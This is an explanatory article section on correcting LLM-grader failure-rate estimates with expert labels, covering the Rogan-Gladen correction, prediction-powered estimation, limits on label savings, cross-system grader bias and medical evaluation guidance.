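A few hundred expert labels are enough to correct the overall failure rate estimated by a model grader. The grader marks every answer, experts label a random sample of the same answers, and evaluators use the sample to estimate the error in the grader's total. The correction applies only to the overall rate, so individual verdicts remain as unreliable as before.

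### From flags to failures

A grader's flags are a mixture of caught failures and false alarms:

observed rate = true failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − true failure rate) × false-alarm rate

Evaluators know the observed rate, and the expert labels give them estimates of the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. Solving for the remaining unknown gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 paper in epidemiology:

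true failure rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are failures, a true rate of 5%. A grader with 80% sensitivity catches 400 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 475 of the 9,500 acceptable answers. It therefore reports 875 failures, or 8.75%, fewer than half of which are real failures. The correction recovers the true rate: (8.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 5%.

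Suppose the false-alarm rate rises to 8% without anyone noticing, perhaps because the company that runs the grader has updated it. The grader now flags 11.6% of the answers. The evaluators still correct for a 5% false-alarm rate, so the corrected rate comes out at 8.8%, even though the system under test hasn't changed.

A much larger error in the sensitivity estimate distorts the corrected rate less. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% unnoticed, the corrected rate would be 3.7%. Sensitivity affects only the 500 failures, while the false-alarm rate applies to the 9,500 acceptable answers. When failures are rare, experts therefore need to label many acceptable answers.

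The denominator, sensitivity minus false-alarm rate, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. A smaller J magnifies errors in the numerator more, so the correction is least stable for weak graders, whose scores need the most correction.

### Combining many grades with a few expert labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the expert labels only to measure the grader. But a random sample of labels is also direct evidence of how often the system fails. Prediction-powered estimation uses that evidence, and lets the grader adjust for the luck of the draw:

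estimate = experts' failure rate in the sample + weight × (grader's rate for all answers − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose experts find 24 failures in a random 400 of the 10,000 answers, or 6%. The grader flagged 10.25% of those 400 but only 8.75% of all the answers, so the sample probably contains more than its share of bad answers. The correction multiplies this 1.5-point difference by a weight and subtracts the result from 6%. A weight of 1 gives an estimate of 4.5%, and a weight of 0.45, which is about the best choice for this grader, gives 5.3%. If the grader is too strict or too lenient, that bias affects both flag rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

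The next table compares the methods for the grader in the example. Each row assumes 400 randomly chosen expert labels and enough model grades that their sampling error is negligible.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin around a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | ±2.3 points |
| Expert labels alone | ±2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±1.7 points |

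Two of the three methods that use the grader do worse than ignoring it. The Rogan-Gladen correction is attractive mainly because evaluators can, in principle, measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for many systems, whereas prediction-powered estimation needs new labels for each system.

### Why the saving is at most half

Even with the best weight, the grader in the example makes 400 expert labels only as informative as about 600. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, with random sampling, no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts can do better. The share of labels the grader saves is at most the squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts', which is about 0.33 here.

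Their main result is that the grader can save at most half of the expert labels, no matter how many answers it marks. The limit applies only to yes-or-no verdicts, when the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers are acceptable. The example meets these conditions, since the grader agrees with the experts on 94.25% of answers and 95% of the answers are acceptable.

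The published proof for yes-or-no verdicts takes several pages of algebra. A shorter argument, adapted from the paper's proof for graders that give probabilities, gives the same limit. Let f be the system's failure rate.

1. Replace each verdict with the chance of failure that it implies. In the example, a flagged answer has a 46% chance of being a failure and an unflagged one a 1.1% chance.
2. Under the theorem's conditions, someone who knows the verdicts can't guess better than by calling every answer acceptable. That guess is wrong for a share f of the answers.
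3. Someone who instead guesses at random, saying "failure" with the implied chance p, is wrong 2p(1 − p) of the time. This can't beat the best guess, so it averages at least f.
4. The uncertainty that remains after seeing a verdict, measured as variance, is p(1 − p). This is half of the random guesser's error rate, so it averages at least f ÷ 2.
5. The variance before seeing any verdicts is f(1 − f), which is less than f. More than half of it therefore remains, and the grader has removed less than half.

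Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving for real graders on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chat questions. The saving stayed below half except when leading models of 2024 graded Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. The proof doesn't depend on these models, which are now old.

The saving in labels may be even smaller on medical rubrics. The same formula, applied to agreement rates on HealthBench, suggests that the three graders in the earlier table for the Zanzibar midwives' assistant would save between 15% and 24% of physicians' labels. Llama-4 Maverick would save the most but missed more than half of the unmet criteria, so a grader that saves more labels isn't necessarily good at finding failures.

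The limit is hard to avoid when failures are rare. If a system fails in 0.5% of its answers, the limit applies to any grader that errs on 0.5% or more, and few graders in this field are close to that accurate. The ceiling is higher when grading is much easier than answering. A grader that makes a quarter as many errors as the system could, at best, make each expert label as useful as eight.

Raw agreement doesn't measure how many expert labels a grader saves either. If a system fails 5% of the time and a grader flags 5% of its answers at random, the grader agrees with the experts on 90.5% of answers and gives the right failure rate, but it saves no labels.

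Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit assumes uniform sampling, and evaluators can do better by choosing which answers the experts read. In the example, experts could label about 126 flagged answers and 274 unflagged ones, then weight each group by its true share. This would shrink the margin to about ±1.4 points, the same as labeling some 990 random answers. The calculation is rough because the 274 unflagged answers would contain only about three failures. Even with the best split, experts would spend two thirds of their time on answers that the grader passed.

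### Reusing one measurement for several systems

Measuring a grader's error rates once and applying them to every system saves many labels, but the rates may differ between systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when they do.

In a hypothetical comparison, system A fails 5% of the time and system B fails 4%. The grader's sensitivity is 80% for both, but its false-alarm rate is 5% for A and 8% for B. The rate might be higher for B because, for example, B cites more recent studies, which GPT-4.1 tended to call fabricated in the Oxford experiments. If evaluators measure the grader's error rates on A's answers and use them to correct both scores, the corrected failure rate is 5% for A and 7.8% for B, so B looks clearly worse even though it fails less often. Grading more answers would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct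 this error.

Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data. Two graders marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The table gives each grader's J for each model's answers.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
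| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders were far better at spotting Qwen's mistakes than Gemma's. A comparison that used one measurement of grader error for both models ranked the less accurate one higher, with high confidence. Mistral Large's J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers is not distinguishable from zero, so its grades would give the correction almost no usable information.

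Simulations gave similar results. When the grader's J was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to both systems gave estimates further from the truth than the grader's raw scores. Prediction-powered estimates were much closer to the truth because each system had its own labels.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between systems and a confidence interval for that difference. Evaluators shouldn't share one measurement across systems if the interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it includes zero. For Mistral Large on math, the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.02, which is compatible with no difference or a large one. A small sample of labels easily passes this check because its intervals are wide. The check also requires labels for every system, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

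A confidence interval for a corrected score needs to account for sampling error in both the expert sample and the graded set. Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from each set, repeats the whole calculation many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two systems on the same cases, evaluators should draw each case together with both systems' answers, because a hard case tends to lower both scores.

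The interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions, and calculates a different interval for each. A hospital mostly cares about accuracy on similar questions, because its patients' cases will differ from those in the test. That interval still doesn't cover questions unlike the ones in the test.

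These corrections seem to be rare in healthcare. In their review of 134 healthcare studies, discussed in the opening section, Li and colleagues found eight that used any form of calibration. They use "calibration" for steps such as swapping the order of two answers or checking whether a grader prefers long ones. These steps can reduce bias but don't estimate how much remains.

### When the failures themselves change

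The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when a system's failure rate changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same. But sensitivity is an average over many kinds of failure, and their proportions rarely stay the same.

In the Oxford experiments, GPT-4.1 flagged 86.4% of planted over-triage errors but only 30.8% of planted dosage errors when told to look for each type. Suppose four fifths of the failures in an expert sample are over-triage and the rest are wrong doses, which makes the grader's sensitivity about 75%. If a hospital later adds a medication service and the proportions reverse, sensitivity falls to 42%. With a true failure rate still at 5% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a correction that still assumes 75% sensitivity would estimate the failure rate at 2.6%, so the corrected score would improve even though dangerous dosage errors had become more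 common.

Using the grader to improve the system creates a similar problem. In the first example, suppose the company blocks every flagged answer. The same grader would flag none of the remaining answers, although about 1.1% of them are failures. Its sensitivity on these answers is therefore zero, and the old correction gives an impossible failure rate of −6.7%. Training a system against a grader has a similar but less exact effect, removing the failures that the grader catches and leaving the ones it misses.

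### Errors that the grader and the system share

A grader can also miss a failure because it shares the system's gap in knowledge. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) call this the "Shared Ignorance Problem" in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. Of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed, 36 used GPT models as graders, and 27 of those used no other model family.

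If a GPT model recommends an outdated treatment and a GPT grader has learned the same outdated advice, the answer passes. Adding graders from the same family doesn't help much. The review cites a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. According to the review, the gaps will probably be worst for rare diseases and for patients who are underrepresented in the training data.

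Agreement-based validation can detect these errors when independent physicians provide the reference labels. A physician who knows that the treatment is outdated will mark the answer as a failure, and if the grader passes it, the grader's measured sensitivity will fall. Li and colleagues argue that this kind of validation can't detect such errors, which is true when the labels come from another model or from people who have already seen the grader's verdict. The correction can account for shared errors if the experts recognize them, the sample contains enough of them, and the answers come from the system under test.

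The last condition is easy to break. Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures by other companies' models but only 50% of failures by models from its own family. Correcting its own family's scores with the 80% figure would turn a true failure rate of 5% into an estimate of about 3%. Fiedler's biology results seem to show this problem, since Gemma 4 was much worse at grading Gemma 3 than at grading Qwen. But Mistral Large had nearly the same trouble with Gemma 3's answers, so belonging to the same family can't be the whole explanation.

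The "Hidden Judge Problem" in the same review concerns programs that evaluate clinical text but are not called graders. Examples include safety filters, programs that rank medical documents for a chatbot to read, and routers that decide which model receives a question. The classifier that missed the private code for self-harm in Ash conversations and OpenAI's detector for signs of psychosis are also programs of this kind. None of the 49 studies checked such a program.

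A correction for the grader's errors can be invalid if a hidden screening step determines which answers the grader receives. If a detector finds 70% of risky conversations and the grader catches 80% of the failures in those, together they catch only 56% of the failures in risky conversations, assuming failures are equally common in the ones the detector misses. Experts who label only the conversations the detector found will measure a catch rate of 80%. To measure the full process, they also need to label a random sample of the conversations it left out.

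Li and colleagues extend the idea to multiple-choice tests, which they say have the same biases as model graders. This goes too far. Multiple-choice tests can mislead, as the triage studies showed, but they are scored by comparing a letter with a key, not by a model that gives higher scores to long answers or its own style.

### What the MedJUDGE framework would require

Of the 49 studies, 13 involved no human evaluators, and the median among the other 36 was only three. Thirty-six of the 49 did not test for any bias, and none tested whether a grader's performance changed over time. None examined whether the grader had the patient's medical history and used it properly, though without that history it may be impossible to tell whether a drug is safe.

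The MedJUDGE framework makes its requirements stricter as the risk to patients rises.

| | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Research and teaching | Records that a clinician checks | Triage or medication alerts |
| Expert validation | Panel at one site | Specialists at several sites | Several institutions, with replication |
| Choice of grader | Preferably a different model family | Test with a different family | Test with a panel of families |
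| Monitoring | Fix the model version and log dates | Recalibrate every quarter | Monitor continuously with fixed cases |

At every risk level, evaluators must also check whether scores change when they reorder the answers, use a different scale or vary the length. For moderate and high risks, they also check for differences between demographic groups and test the grader on known errors of varying severity. No study in the review had tested whether a grader distinguishes minor errors from life-threatening ones. Under the framework, institutions keep adding experts until another one changes the measured agreement by less than about 0.05.

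These habits are sensible, but the numerical limits need work, and Li and colleagues call them starting points. For continuous monitoring, they propose regrading a fixed set of cases and raising an alert if performance moves more than 5% from its baseline. The drift in the first example would not trigger that alert, because the share of acceptable answers that the grader passed fell only from 95% to 92%. Yet the corrected failure rate rose from 5% to 8.8%. A service with rare failures needs a much tighter limit on false-alarm drift, and the fixed set must contain enough acceptable answers to measure that drift. Fixed cases would also miss any change in the system's own answers, so fresh expert labels are still necessary.

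### Training the grader on physicians' labels

Evaluators can also try to reduce the grader's errors before correcting for them. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) did this for a Chinese medical test with 2,500 cases and 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 52,209 verdicts from physicians.

The training data came from answers by 12 models and the check used answers by 11 others, so the check is a useful test of whether a grader works on answers from a new system. Two groups of physicians marked the same 82,500 criteria from 250 cases. The table gives each grader's macro F1.

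| Grader | Against the first group | Against the second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The trained model agreed more closely with both groups than GPT-5.1 did, although GPT-5.1 is far more capable in general. The two groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers. A grader trained on many physicians' verdicts can match each group more closely than the groups match each other, presumably because it learns the habits they share, which may include shared mistakes.

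Physician training therefore improved the grader on unfamiliar systems, but the data were split by model rather than by case. The result doesn't show whether the gain would be as large for new kinds of patients, which matters more when a hospital adds a service.

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless use GPT-5.1 for the main scores. They prefer a grader that hasn't trained on the benchmark's own labels, and they regard its strictness as conservative. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the physicians, so a published score could be well below what physicians would have given the same answers.

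That strictness also distorts the benchmark's threshold. An answer earns no credit in the main score unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria. Zheng and colleagues chose 10 because physicians' answers met an average of 10.19 criteria when other physicians graded them. But GPT-5.1 grades the models' answers. If it were equally strict on every answer, it would find that an answer met about seven criteria where physicians would find 10. The models therefore face a higher bar than the physicians did. The comparison would be fairer if GPT-5.1 also graded the physicians' answers and the threshold were based on those grades. The 82,500 paired verdicts could also be used to correct each model's score separately.

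### Official guidance on automated tests

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models, and asked for comments by the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, but considers them useful when time, expertise or money is short.

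*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives more specific advice on graders. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries. The document tells evaluators to compare a model grader with human judgments on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered estimation as one way to improve reliability. It also advises them to keep the grader's logs and to adjust their prompts on cases they don't use for the final score.

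That advice depends on the sample being representative. Evaluators shouldn't correct scores using error rates from a sample of deliberately difficult answers, like the Macquarie physician's in the triage study, unless they know how to weight the sample to match the full set.

Fiedler's results show that one grader can have very different error rates on two systems, so the network's guide is too optimistic about comparisons between systems. It advises using the same criteria and the same grader for every system so that differences in scores reflect the answers and not how they were judged. Using one grader is still better than mixing several, given how much HealthBench scores changed when researchers replaced GPT-4.1. But checking whether the comparison is fair requires expert labels for both systems.

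The guide also warns that deciding to automate can lead evaluators to favor what a machine can score easily. This has happened to some extent in medicine, where it is easier to check whether an answer mentions an emergency department than whether a worried patient would understand from it that they should go tonight.

NIST has since moved beyond ready-made benchmarks with AI 200-2, an August 2026 draft that sets out a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In principle, this suits a hospital better than a general test because the hospital can choose cases that resemble its own patients, though its staff will still have to think of those cases.

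### Cases and criteria that nobody wrote

The errors a correction can fix depend on what evaluators ask the experts to do. If physicians grade answers with the same rubric as the model grader, the correction estimates the score the physicians would have given using that rubric, so the answer that suggests aspirin to the man on warfarin would still get full marks.

Evaluators could instead ask physicians whether the whole answer is safe. The aspirin then counts as a failure that the rubric-based score missed, which lowers the measured sensitivity. This lets the correction account for unwritten criteria, but low sensitivity makes it unstable. HealthBench scores registered roughly one in five planted errors. With a sensitivity of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, J is only 0.15, so a one-point error in the estimated false-alarm rate moves the corrected failure rate by more than six points. Prediction-powered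 estimation would be more stable, but at a true failure rate of 5% the grader would reduce the number of physician labels needed by only about 2%.

Missing cases are harder to deal with, because there is no answer for anyone to label. Suppose a test represents 90% of the conversations a service receives, and the failure rate on the test is 5% after perfect correction for the grader's errors. If nothing is known about the other 10%, the service's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%. Narrowing that range requires a sample of the conversations the test left out, because more expert labels on the existing cases would not change it.
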